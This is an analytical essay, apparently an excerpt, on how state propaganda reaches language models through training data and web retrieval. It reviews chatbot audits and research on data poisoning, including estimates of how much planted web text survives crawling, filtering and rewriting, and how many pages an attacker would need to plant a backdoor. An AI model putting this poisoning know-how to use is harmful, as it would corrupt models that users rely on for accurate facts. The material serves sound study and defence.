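DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council that investigates influence operations, searched Common Crawl for known propaganda. The archive held 37 articles from the English-language site of the Pravda network in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. The site makes collection easy by publishing a sitemap, a list of its pages that crawlers can follow. DFRLab concluded that this material will "almost certainly" skew what future models say about subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. It could not test this prediction because its test model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, was trained on text up to December 2023, and the network published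 most of its articles later.

DFRLab was able to test Llama on an older article, a January 2023 story by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. The story was part of a long campaign that accused the two countries of developing weapons there. Common Crawl saved the page at least 17 times that year. When DFRLab gave Llama the opening sentence, the model reproduced the rest almost word for word.

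A false claim about weapons had therefore passed from state-controlled media into the weights of a major model. However, reproducing the claim does not show that the model treats it as true. This version of Llama has had no instruction tuning, so it might be just as likely to continue a fact-checker's article. Testing which account it treats as true would require asking about the laboratories without quoting RT.

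The biolabs story also differs from a false claim about a missile's range because it accuses an enemy of having weapons. The accused governments denied it publicly, so the training text probably included some rebuttals. DFRLab thinks there were few, because media outside Russia wrote little about the subject. If that is right, the story had some of the advantage that a deception gains when a state also hides the truth.

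In 2023, Common Crawl also saved nearly 10,000 pages from Reliable Russian News, a site belonging to Doppelgänger, a long-running Russian propaganda operation. DFRLab could not get Llama to reproduce any of them, and concluded that being in the archive does not guarantee being in a model. Meta filters and removes duplicates from its data before training, which may have eliminated these pages. But Llama may also have trained on them without memorising them. Models can repeat only a small part of what they have learned from, so a failed recall test is weaker evidence than a successful one.

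Common Crawl's crawler saved no article text from the pages DFRLab checked in Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms that distributes state media under other names. The network's pages load their text with JavaScript, code that runs in the reader's browser, and the crawler doesn't run such code. The same sites also carry paid press releases as plain text, and Llama reproduced one almost verbatim, an announcement by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN of a documentary about the Iraq War. The way the pages were built seems to have partly determined whether Chinese state text reached this model.

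### Who supplies the news that crawlers can still collect

*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) counted state media on a far larger scale. Its dataset, released in October 2026, contains 118 million state media articles in 114 languages, extracted from the open training set FineWeb and its multilingual counterpart, FineWeb-2. The dataset covers editorially independent public broadcasters such as the BBC as well as state-controlled media. Among its English pages, the share from state-controlled outlets rose from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2025.

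Most of the rise came in two jumps. In 2016 the number of pages from controlled outlets more than doubled. In late 2024 the number from independent outlets fell several-fold because publishers began to block crawlers to keep their work from AI companies. The number from controlled outlets changed much less, so their share of the remaining news grew.

The 93 percent is the controlled outlets' share of state media, not of the web. All state media together made up 0.36 percent of English pages in 2013, about 0.6 percent in early 2017 and 0.19 percent in 2025. Multiplying these figures by the controlled outlets' share of state media at each date gives those outlets about 0.14 percent of all English pages in 2013, nearly 0.4 percent in early 2017 and 0.18 percent in 2025. Their share of English pages has therefore roughly halved since early 2017.

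The classification also affects the result. Li and colleagues applied the 2025 labels to every year, and in 2025 the agency that runs Voice of America moved from independent to controlled. With the 2022 labels, the share still rises sharply, from 33 to 82 percent.

Those who believe that state text already shapes models can reply that it should be compared with other pages on the same subject, not with the whole web, because what a model learns about a missile depends on the few pages that discuss it. In CulturaX, state wording appeared in under 2 percent of Chinese documents but in up to 24 percent of those on some political subjects. The 300 pages about the Tarn would be a negligible part of a crawl of two billion, but they would still be a model's only source on its range. Li and colleagues agree that a share of news pages would be more informative, but they did not calculate one.

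State media supply a substantial share of the web pages in some small languages, including 17.8 percent of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb-2, 8.3 percent of the Turkmen and 7.8 percent of the Belarusian. Independent broadcasters account for the entire 7.7 percent share in Norwegian Nynorsk and 6.8 percent in Māori, so a high share does not always indicate government control. The share for Chinese is only 0.2 percent, but Li and colleagues identify state media by web address, which misses the official wording that Waight and colleagues found on other sites.

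The volume of state publishing can also determine whose version of an event is available in English. Li and colleagues compared 215,984 English articles from state-controlled Russian outlets with 4,066 from Ukrainian ones, using a language model to extract factual statements. On most topics related to Crimea, including Russia's Black Sea Fleet, 95 to 99 percent of the statements came from the Russian side. Russian articles said that Crimea had "rejoined" Russia, while Ukrainian ones said that Russia had "annexed" it. The two sides were much closer to balance in their own languages. The comparison leaves out private newspapers and other countries' state media, so a model's training text on Crimea is less one-sided than these figures suggest.

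### State media as a retrieved source

Li and colleagues also tested what happens when a model retrieves state media while it answers. They used 720 questions about 251 disputed territories and asked about each territory in the languages of the countries that claim it. For Crimea, they asked in Russian, Ukrainian and English, and the model had to choose between Russia and Ukraine. Four models answered without documents, with passages from Wikipedia, or with passages from state media. The team measured accuracy by how often the English answers agreed with Wikipedia.

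Passages from Wikipedia improved accuracy in seven of eight tests, though Wikipedia was also the answer key. Passages from state media lowered it in eight of sixteen tests and raised it in two. The state media passages also moved the answers closer to the claims of the country that published them.

This pull was strongest when the system retrieved only articles from the country whose language was used in the question. English articles, which governments aim at foreigners, had more effect than articles in the national language. With English articles, answers from two of the models, Llama 3.1 8B and Command-R, agreed with Wikipedia more than twice as often in the language of the country that controls a territory as in the languages of its rivals. Mixing articles from all the claimants made the answers more consistent across languages but also the least accurate.

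These tests gave the models only state media to read, whereas a real search would usually return other sources too. The models were also old by October 2026, and Li and colleagues left repeating the tests on newer ones for later work. Even so, state text changed the models' answers through retrieval alone.

### From favourable answers to false facts

Whether a country's elections are fair is partly a matter of judgement, so a model could become more favourable to a government without changing any fact or number it gives. Factual errors did appear in the pretraining experiment, but state text was not needed to produce them. The version of Llama trained on web pages with little or no state text described China's elections as a multi-party system.

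Waight and colleagues did test facts in one side study, on vaccination. They collected the official childhood schedules of 59 countries and asked three models, in each country's main language but without naming the country, at what age in months a child should receive a particular dose. In most cases the models gave the American age, whatever the language. For the 487 doses where a country's schedule differs from the American one, the team estimated that GPT-4o gives the national figure about 8 percent of the time if 60 percent of the language's speakers live in the country, and almost 17 percent of the time if 98 percent do.

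A model can therefore learn a number that a government publishes and repeat it when someone asks in the right language. Much more often, though, the answer was the American number. The schedules are also true, and no health ministry hides the data behind them. Experiments that insert chosen falsehoods into training text test more directly whether a model would adopt a false number.

Waight and colleagues expect an institution's influence to be strongest when it produces a large amount of text on the subject, words its main claims consistently, and writes in a language that is scarce in training data and that few people outside the country use. A government that hides its test data comes close to meeting the first condition, because nobody else can publish measurements. Consistent wording is easier with a single figure for a missile's range than with a slogan. The language condition will often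 fail, because much of what foreign analysts write about missiles is in English, and a deceiver wants foreigners to read the claim.

If weapons follow the same pattern, models should repeat the Tarn's false range of 2,000 kilometres most often in the language of its home country, and least often in English once a foreign institute has published its estimate of 1,400. Researchers could test this on real weapons with disputed ranges by asking models for the same figure in both languages with search switched off.

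## The case that web search and missing coverage matter more

Some researchers think most of the false answers that have caused alarm come from web searches on obscure subjects, where the model finds few pages and repeats their claims. If so, the number of reliable pages on a subject matters more than the volume of propaganda, which may have changed the models' weights very little.

The evidence comes from audits, in which researchers ask chatbots prepared questions and score the answers. Nearly all the questions cover propaganda about elections, politicians and the war in Ukraine. A few cover supposed biological weapons or military events, such as the capture of a village, but none cover how well a weapon performs.

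### The Pravda network and the 33 percent

In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated falsehoods spread by the Pravda network in 33 percent of their answers. The network began in April 2022, two months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds*, it had grown to about 150 sites aimed at 49 countries, in dozens of languages. It only republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The American Sunlight Project put its output at more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, and NewsGuard found at least 207 false claims among them. According to EUvsDisinfo, Viginum, the French agency that tracks foreign interference online, had already exposed the network in February 2024.

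NewsGuard believes the network's real audience is machines. DFRLab, which found the network's pages in Common Crawl, also thinks it is almost certainly meant to influence language models' output. John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, told a conference of Russian officials that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". But this is evidence of what propagandists hope for, and Dougan had an obvious reason to impress the officials.

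NewsGuard blamed both "search results and web crawlers" for the false answers. The 33 percent figure therefore combines the effects of retrieval and training, and does not show how much each contributed.

### How the questions and the counting produce the gap

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, tried to check NewsGuard's finding and got a far lower rate. On 22 April 2025 they put 13 yes-or-no questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, asking each chatbot every question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5 percent) confirmed the false claim and 34 (8 percent) linked to a Pravda site.

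Of the 13 questions, five came from NewsGuard's report, including whether President Zelensky had banned the social network Truth Social. Three were about stories that major news outlets had widely debunked, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine. The other five copied details that appeared only in Pravda stories, such as whether a Russian Iskander missile had killed NATO generals in the city of Sumy. Four of the 13 concerned supposed American biological weapons laboratories.

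Part of the gap between 33 and 5 percent probably comes from how the auditors phrased their questions. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *AI chatbots spread Russian propaganda* describes a 2024 audit in which NewsGuard put each of 19 false stories to the chatbots in three ways: as a neutral question, as a leading question that assumed the story was true, and as a request from a user who wanted help spreading it. NewsGuard used the same three styles in May 2025, so it very likely used them in March as well. Alyukov and colleagues asked only neutral questions. For example, a chatbot that repeated the falsehood in only 5 percent of its answers to neutral questions, but in 35 percent to leading ones and 60 percent to malicious requests, would average 33 percent across the three styles.

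They also object that NewsGuard's questions were obscure, but obscurity cannot explain much of the gap, because 10 of their own 13 questions either came from NewsGuard or were just as obscure.

The rules for counting differed too. Alyukov and colleagues counted an answer as false only if it confirmed the claim. They say NewsGuard also counted answers that mentioned a claim while flagging it as disinformation. The number of such answers is unknown because NewsGuard did not publish its full set of questions or its scoring rules. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* says the company reports only combined results because the problem affects the whole industry. That is a reason to withhold each chatbot's score, but it doesn't justify withholding the questions.

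Neither figure measures how often ordinary users receive Russian falsehoods, since few people ask about NATO generals in Sumy. The 33 percent figure is closer to the result of a stress test, and the 5 percent figure is closer to what someone would get if they came across one of these stories and asked whether it was true.

### Why missing coverage looked like the cause

Alyukov and colleagues argue that the chatbots linked to Pravda sites because of data voids, meaning subjects that few reliable sources cover. None of the chatbots' 96 answers to the three questions about well-known stories linked to a Pravda site. Such links appeared in 14 of the 160 answers to NewsGuard's questions and in 20 of the 160 answers to questions copied from Pravda stories. Alyukov and colleagues reason that if the network had succeeded in grooming the models, its links should have appeared on every kind of subject.

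Web search and missing coverage explain the links to Pravda better than they explain the false answers. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 false answers and never linked to Pravda. Copilot supplied 28 of the 34 links, mostly in answers that rejected or questioned the claim. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a falsehood, so the other 17 false answers came from somewhere else, possibly other websites, the models' weights or guesswork. Alyukov and colleagues think guesswork is unlikely, because several chatbots made the same mistakes and none invented web addresses, but they did not test for it or repeat the questions with search switched off.

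False claims that fill a data void may still have been planted deliberately. Alyukov and colleagues argue that the Pravda network is not trying to exploit voids, because it copies stories whether or not Western media cover them instead of concentrating on obscure topics. But a network that republishes millions of articles will fill many voids without aiming at them. A successful denial operation also creates a void on purpose, so for weapons it makes little sense to treat missing coverage and manipulation as competing explanations.

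The two camps disagree less than their headlines suggest. In *'Data Voids' Cause AI Models to Spread Russian Disinformation*, NewsGuard's co-chief executive, Crovitz, also blames data voids and argues that unreliable sites are often the only news sources that models can reach.

### Better results with newer chatbots

In July 2026, NPR, the American public broadcaster, and NewsGuard jointly tested six popular chatbots with web access and published the method in detail. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* used 15 false stories from Russia, China, Iran and their allies, all of which first appeared since December 2025. The researchers wrote a neutral question and a leading question about each story, and asked each chatbot all 30.

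NPR scored each answer on whether it opened with a correct reply or challenged the false premise, whether it accurately analysed the premise or its sources at any point, and whether it reached the right conclusion. It counted an answer that did all three as a debunk, one that did none as a complete failure, and anything in between as muddled. On average, the chatbots debunked about three-quarters of the stories. For example, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June, Kremlin-aligned outlets blamed Ukraine. When NPR's researchers asked why Ukraine had bombed the monastery, every chatbot corrected them.

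One of Meta AI's answers shows why NPR needed the middle category. Asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to the French magazine Le Point. The magazine had never published it, but pro-Russian sites had circulated a video imitating the magazine. In the sixth paragraph of its answer, Meta AI added that it could find no confirmation from either government. Without a middle category, whether this answer passed would depend on whether a researcher counted every repetition as a failure or only flat endorsements.

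NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search, counting a search engine as failing if the only relevant links on its first page repeated the falsehood uncritically. Search engines failed by this measure more often than the chatbots failed to challenge the stories. The AI summaries that search engines show above their links also failed more often than the chatbots. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, while Bing's failed to debunk most of those for which it produced a summary. Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the answers marked as failures contained useful context.

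The chatbots and the search engines linked to state-aligned sites at similar rates. This supports the view that the falsehoods enter through search, since a chatbot that finds the same pages as a search engine has the same gaps in coverage. But the chatbots handled those pages better than a reader who simply trusted the links would. Claude was a partial exception, because state-aligned sources appeared more often in its failed answers than in its successful ones.

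### Volnoye

Of these audits, the Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) comes closest to covering deception by a military. It tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large with a question about Volnoye, a village in Ukraine's Dnipropetrovsk region. Russia's defence ministry announced in July 2026 that its troops had taken the village. Russian state media reported the announcement, but mainstream outlets did not. The index, a British non-profit, says the capture never happened.

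The paper based its questions on stories that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media hardly mention. It collected 128 answers from each model about contested or false claims. Claude repeated the claim in 70 percent of its answers and Mistral in 71 percent.

Those rates are more than ten times the 5 percent that Alyukov and colleagues found, but repeating a claim includes reporting who made it and warning that nobody has confirmed it. The Global Disinformation Index therefore sorted the answers into four types, and Mistral produced all four in response to the same question about Volnoye, which the researchers asked eight times:

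- A *clean* answer does not repeat the claim. Mistral said that it had found no evidence of the capture, and that the Institute for the Study of War, an American group that maps the front line, did not list the village among recent Russian gains.
- A *flagged* answer repeats the claim, names its source and gives a specific warning. Mistral attributed the capture to the ministry and added that Russia sometimes exaggerates its advances.
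- A *no judgment* answer names the source without any warning. Mistral reported that, according to the ministry, Russian forces had taken the village.
- An answer that is *presented as true* states the claim as fact. Mistral said that Russia "has taken control of the village", and that nothing suggested Ukraine had retaken it.

Among answers that repeated a claim, Mistral presented it as true in 48 percent and Claude in 28 percent, while Claude flagged or contradicted it in 60 percent and Mistral in 20 percent. As a share of all 128 answers, Mistral presented the claim as true in about 34 percent and Claude in about 20 percent. Claude's answer on Volnoye included the caveat that every report it had found came from Russian state media citing the ministry, and that it could not find confirmation from Ukrainian officials or independent monitors.

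Claude's answer is the most useful one quoted in the study because it gives the number of independent sources. For the Tarn, a similar answer would trace all 300 pages to one announcement. Claude's answer is also more careful than the study's verdict. If independent monitors do not list a village among Russia's gains, that is some evidence that Russia has not taken it, but monitors can lag behind events, and the ministry's announcements are sometimes true. A scoring scheme that treats every unconfirmed official claim as false would penalise a model for repeating those that turn out to be true.

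The high rates apply only to subjects chosen for their poor coverage, so they don't show how often users ask about such subjects. The study does make a strong case that the models got the ministry's claim about Volnoye through retrieval, since the ministry made it only weeks before the test, almost certainly too late for either model to have trained on it.

In the first hours after a military event, reliable coverage is missing for almost any claim about it. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, an AI-generated video of a destroyed airport spread on X, and users asked Grok, the platform's chatbot, whether it was real. Researchers at the Atlantic Council found that Grok switched between confirming and denying the damage, sometimes within the same minute. That gap in coverage soon closed because reporters can visit an airport, but a gap about a missile's range can last for decades.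 NPR's 2026 test included false stories from Iran, but its averages do not separate military claims from the rest.

### What a list of excluded sites changed

If false answers come from retrieved pages, keeping those pages out of the search results should improve the answers. The Global Disinformation Index tried this with Claude. It drew up a list of 191 sites to exclude and compared 34 answers given without the list to 34 matched answers given with it. Listed sites appeared in the search results for 30 of the answers given without the list and one of those given with it.

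The answers themselves did not measurably improve. Ten of 34 agreed with the claim in one condition and 13 of 34 in the other. Treating the answers as independent, the margin of error on that difference is about 22 percentage points, so the test could have missed a substantial benefit. The Global Disinformation Index says the numbers are too small to show a difference and recommends such lists only as a partial solution.

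If removing the listed websites really does fail, the reason may be that the claim also appears on sites nobody would exclude, such as a news agency quoting the ministry. NewsGuard's *Two data filters appear able to protect LLMs from Russian infection* reports more encouraging results from an experiment in which analysts added two sets of the company's data to commercial models as guardrails. NewsGuard sells such data, so an independent replication would be stronger evidence than its own test.

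### State sources on well-covered subjects

The largest of the audits does not fit the data void explanation. In *LLM grooming, measured*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) analysed 18,263 answers related to Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election from Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's search tool and Google's AI Overviews. They work with the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga, a research body that NATO accredits but does not command. About a quarter of Latvia's population is ethnically Russian, and many voters look for news in Russian.

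In 34.6 percent of cases, answers in Russian cited sources that a hostile state owns or influences, compared with 9.8 percent in English and 4.0 percent in Latvian. The Pravda network accounted for 1 percent of those citations, and most of the rest went to openly Russian state media and institutions. These sources appeared most often on well-documented topics, and the assistants rarely told users that a state was behind them. The answers were still generally factual.

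The Pravda network published millions of articles but received only 1 percent of the citations, far less than expected if bulk publishing were what got state material into answers. State sources also did not cluster on subjects that nobody else covers, as they should have if data voids were the main cause.

Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues blame the way the assistants select sources. The share of hostile sources did not rise as the election approached, and they would expect a coordinated campaign to raise it. This is good evidence against a last-minute push, but a campaign that had run steadily for years would also have left the share unchanged. A comparison with Sweden's 2026 election gave a similar result, with hostile sources in 20.9 percent of the Russian answers, so the cause is not specific to Latvia.

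Another audit also suggests that asking in Russian makes a large difference. Policy Genome's *Narrative Monitor* found Russian state or state-linked media in the search results for 14 of 98 Russian answers, and for none of the 98 matching English ones. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) found that almost a fifth of chatbot answers about the war in Ukraine cited sources attributed to the Russian state. That test covered five western European languages, and the choice among them made little difference. Spanish and Italian questions each produced such sources in 12 of 60 results, compared with 9 of 60 for German and French, according to a press release from its publisher, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD's *Talking Points*). Questions about peace talks produced twice as many citations of Russian state sources as questions about Ukrainian refugees. Peace talks are not a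 neglected subject, so this result also fits poorly with the data void explanation.

A likely reason is that search tools favour pages in the language of the question, and the Russian state publishes a great deal in Russian under established names. The European Union blocked the state outlets RT and Sputnik in 2022, but The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026) reports that Reporters Without Borders found most chatbots still give users access to content from sanctioned outlets. Re:Baltica's *Experiment*, a smaller Baltic test in 2025, found that four of the five free chatbots it tried referred to Kremlin-funded or Kremlin-aligned sites.

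The Latvian audit supports the claim about search but not the one about missing coverage. Search does bring state material into answers, but often on subjects with plenty of other coverage.

The two findings are easier to reconcile if we distinguish citing a source from repeating its false claims. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues mainly measured which sources the assistants cited, while the Global Disinformation Index measured which claims the models repeated. An assistant that reads a Russian state report about an election alongside ten other reports may cite it and still get the facts right, but if it finds only state reports about Volnoye, it has no other source to correct them with. A working paper by Morgan Wack, a political scientist at the University of Zurich, supports this reading. NPR reports that Wack found AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources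 are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. So missing coverage may explain most of the false answers even if it doesn't explain most of the state citations.

### A fake human rights group

The British think tank Demos audited a case in which someone may have tried to manipulate what language models retrieve. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Wagner mercenary group, founded the Foundation to Battle Injustice in 2021. It poses as a human rights organisation, and the United States and the European Union have sanctioned it. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that Demos took 50 claims from ten of the foundation's articles and questioned five models about them in English, French and German. Some of the claims were lurid, such as that Ukraine puts the bodies of dead soldiers into meat products.

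Of 3,000 answers, 16.6 percent endorsed the group's claims or treated them as a legitimate part of a debate. Another 30.9 percent discussed the subject without revealing that the source was under sanctions, and about 52 percent rejected or debunked the claims. The models cited the group's material through 437 different links. Carl Miller, who led the research, calls this "synthetic laundering" because it makes one source look like many.

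Miller (2026) argues in *AI Manipulation* that the group prepared its pages for AI systems. He notes that 98 percent of the pages his team examined let AI crawlers extract unlimited text, and that the pages contain little hedging and many statistics, which models may mistake for signs of authority. The crawler setting is weak evidence. *Haversack of RAG*, a critical blog post by flyingpenguin, observes that a common plugin for WordPress, the publishing software, adds the setting by default, and that Demos's own announcement of the report has it too. Companies also questioned the choice of models. OpenAI said that the one tested had been available only to developers and had since been retired.

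The same critic mainly objects that Demos never checked whether the models had learned the stories in training. The links show that the models retrieved the group's pages in at least some cases, but there was no second run with search switched off, so nobody knows how many of the false answers would have remained.

### Telling retrieval from training

NewsGuard's March 2025 audit and the reply by Alyukov and colleagues have the same limitation as the Demos study. All three studies tested models that could search the web, and many of the claims were old enough to be in the models' training text. The studies can show that chatbots repeat falsehoods or link to certain sites, but not how much search and training each contribute. The Latvian audit counted citations, so it measures retrieval directly but not what the models had already learned.

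Two of the audits used claims too recent for training to be a likely source. All of NPR's stories first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026, and the announcement about Volnoye was weeks old when the models repeated it. Training can still affect the result indirectly, since a model trained on hundreds of earlier accusations against Ukraine may be more likely to repeat a new one.

Even when a search returns a page, that doesn't prove the page influenced the model's answer. Policy Genome's *Case* (2026) describes asking Mistral Medium 3.5, in Russian, whether Armenia's 2026 election had denied voters a real choice. In two rounds, the search returned the same article from a site under EU sanctions. In one round, the model repeated the article's arguments in the same order and concluded that voters had largely lost a full choice. In the other, it cited international observers, said that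 voters did have a real choice, and attributed the article's arguments to "some analysts". The matching order of the arguments in the first answer is much better evidence of the article's influence than a link would be.

The Institute of the Estonian Language audited 60 models by asking them 75 questions on 14 propaganda themes in English, Estonian and Russian. *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (2026) reports that the models had no web search or other tools, and that another AI model, calibrated against human experts, scored the answers. Claude models took six of the top ten places. Euronews (2026) reported that all four Mistral models were likely to use Russian propaganda in their answers.

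Retrieval cannot explain those failures, so search is not the whole problem. But not all of the failures show that the models had learned falsehoods. Some of the questions contained a false assumption, and others were malicious requests for misinformation. A model that goes along with either kind of prompt may just be too compliant.

Policy Genome ran some of its questions both with and without search. In two of three test rounds without search, the Chinese model Qwen3.7 Plus correctly confirmed in Russian that Romania had annulled the first round of its 2024 presidential election, but denied it in English and Romanian. The same weights can therefore produce different factual claims in different languages, as the vaccination study by Waight and colleagues also suggested.

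Missing coverage can also affect what a model learns in training. NPR reports that Wack and other researchers found that including fact-checking articles in a model's training data may greatly improve its answers. If nobody has debunked a falsehood, neither the training data nor the search results will contain a correction.

Most claims about weapons are old enough that a model repeating one may have learned it in training. A missile range announced ten years ago is in both the training text and today's search results. To tell which source the model used, an auditor would have to ask the question without search, then with it, and then with the official announcement and all its copies removed from the results. The Global Disinformation Index's experiment came closest to that last step, but it removed sites rather than copies of a claim.

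## How much planted text survives on its way into a model

There is a dispute over whether training or web search causes chatbots' false answers. For training to be the cause, text planted on the web has to reach the training data, and its effect has to outlast the later stages of training. If either step usually fails, search is the more likely cause. Researchers have measured both steps using altered images, comparisons between companies, deliberately faulty technical text and state media in general, but not false claims about weapons.

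### Two weaknesses found in 2023

Most early research on data poisoning assumed that an attacker could already change the training data, and studied the effects. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) investigated whether an outsider could get anything into a large dataset, and found two ways to do it.

Many image datasets contained only links and captions, so each user had to download the pictures from the original sites. Some of those sites' domain names had expired, and anyone who bought them could have changed what later users received. About 60 dollars a year would have bought control of 0.01 percent of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which each list several hundred million. Researchers bought a few of these domains, served no images from them, and counted more than 800 downloads that a malicious owner could have altered.

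The second weakness concerned Wikipedia. Developers train on periodic copies of the encyclopedia, and a false edit made just before an article is copied stays in the copy even if editors undo it minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimated from past editing records alone that an attacker could have planted false edits in 6.5 percent of English articles this way. They expected editing limits and bans to keep a real attacker well below that figure.

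The researchers found no signs that anyone had used expired domains to poison two of the image datasets. The maintainers of six datasets have since published a digital fingerprint for each image, so that download software can reject altered files. The researchers also advised Wikipedia to copy articles in random order or to hold each copy back until editors have had time to correct it. Neither remedy works for Common Crawl, which has no trusted original to compare a page with and no editors to undo a false statement. Fingerprints would not catch a ministry's false claim anyway, because they detect changes to a page and the claim was there from the start.

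### One probability for each stage

Graf and colleagues object that the earlier work covered too little of the training data and did not follow planted text through filtering. Wikipedia supplies only 0.067 percent of the documents in Dolma 3. Their own method, HALFLIFE, estimates the chance that text placed on somebody else's web page ends up in a training set. It multiplies three probabilities, each conditional on the stage before:

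P(included) = P(page accepts outside text) × P(crawler captures it) × P(it survives filtering)

They applied the formula to public comment sections. In a sample of 181,857 pages from a late 2025 crawl, they detected comments on 3.4 percent. They posted nothing on real sites. Instead they took saved copies of pages, replaced the existing comments with short passages of their own, and ran the result through the software that prepares Dolma 3. Text extraction kept 71.9 percent of the passages. General rules on matters such as length and repetition then passed 28.8 percent of the pages, the language filter passed 40.4 percent of those, and the quality classifier passed 47.1 percent of the remainder. Multiplying the last three figures gives 0.055, so the whole estimate is:

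0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

That is about 0.13 percent, although the paper's introduction gives 0.15 percent. The chance is small, but 0.13 percent of Common Crawl's pages is more text than Wikipedia contributes to Dolma 3.

Earlier work found that 250 documents are enough to install a backdoor. With a 0.13 percent chance of inclusion per page, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages for that many to survive. Most attempts would fail immediately, because only about 6,500 of those pages would have a comment section. The estimate also favors the attacker by treating every comment section as open. In a larger count by the same team, fewer than a quarter of the pages with comments let visitors post without an account. If the attacker could use only those, the chance of inclusion would fall to about 0.03 percent and the number of attempts would rise above 800,000. Spam filters and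 moderators, which the team did not model, would reduce the chance further.

Whether planted text survives filtering seems to depend more on the host page than on the planted words. Pages with planted comments survived 5.5 percent of the time, compared with 7.2 percent for pages with their original comments, a difference the researchers did not consider significant. Using a language model to repeatedly reword the planted text, with feedback from the filters, did not significantly improve the text's chance of surviving.

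Advertisements fail almost completely as a way to get planted text into a model. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements. About 93 percent of the slots were empty containers that fill only when a browser runs the page's code. Even when the team loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser, none of the readable text in the slots came from an advertiser.

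### Filters that do not test for truth

Some opponents of AI run web services that answer crawlers with deliberate errors or endless generated pages. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) traced the output of several in *Anti-AI in the Wild*. One service, Poison Fountain, produces fluent technical prose and computer code. Of the prose documents the team checked by hand, 69.6 percent contained at least one error and 41.8 percent stated an invented fact.

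In the first half of 2026, Common Crawl saved 564 distinct documents from three such sites, 14 of them from Poison Fountain. The team also searched 443 million documents in FineWeb and found one page of deliberately bad text, which was gibberish from a trap designed to waste crawlers' time. So such text can reach a published training set, but this example was rare and too incoherent to teach a model a false claim.

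Zhang and colleagues also rebuilt the filtering steps of three open datasets and measured how much of each kind of text passed:

| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain prose | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |

Most of the Poison Fountain prose that failed broke a rule that most words must contain a letter, and genuine documentation breaks that rule even more often. No filter removed a document because it was wrong. In a separate test on code, 93.6 percent of Poison Fountain's output passed, compared with 95.0 percent of ordinary code. The 0.055 in the HALFLIFE estimate comes from Dolma 3 alone, and datasets differ so much that it is weak evidence of how much would survive another developer's filters.

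An older filter also failed to favor accurate sources. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the quality filter that OpenAI had described for GPT-3. It scored professional news above articles from high school newspapers, but its scores did not differ between about 9,900 articles from news outlets rated high for factual accuracy and 7,700 from outlets rated low.

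Developers may also come to filter less. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models on small samples of Common Crawl. Models that were large enough and trained for long enough predicted text better when trained on the raw sample than on any filtered version. They estimate that doing the same with the whole archive would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, about 2,000 times as many as the largest training runs they cite. Without any filtering, the HALFLIFE estimate for comments would be 0.034 × 0.719, or 2.4 percent, about 18 times as high as with filtering.

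In a brief check of four school and university subjects, documents that supported a known fact outnumbered those that contradicted it by more than ten to one. False text that rare is expected to do little damage. This expectation does not apply to a weapon like the Tarn, because nobody outside its government has been able to publish its true range.

### What rewriting and later training remove

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested this by asking GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase pages in the style of Wikipedia. Claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3 percent of documents. Strings of random characters survived in 1.2 percent, and the trigger for one backdoor in 6.7 percent. Rewriting therefore works much better against backdoors than against implanted beliefs. A false figure for a missile's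 range is a plain statement, so a good paraphrase would keep it.

To test whether surviving text changes a model, the same team trained models from scratch with between 65 million and 1.3 billion weights. They added passages that favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. These passages made up 0.1, 0.01 or 0.001 percent of the training text. The team then asked 20 new questions about each pair of companies and compared the probabilities the model gave to two answers that differed only in the companies' names.

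The largest model preferred the favoured company 52.5 percent of the time when its training text contained no planted passages. The rate rose to 63.7 percent when 0.001 percent of the text was planted, and to 71.2 percent at 0.01 percent. Another tenfold increase, to 0.1 percent, made almost no difference.

Instruction tuning on examples with nothing planted in them then removed much of the effect, and removed more in larger models. At the highest dose, the smallest model's shift towards the favoured company fell from 18.6 percentage points to 7.4, while the largest model's fell from 19.0 to 2.6. The test had so few questions that a shift of 2.6 points may be chance. The largest model kept no measurable preference when the planted passages had no question and answer labels, which made them most like ordinary web text.

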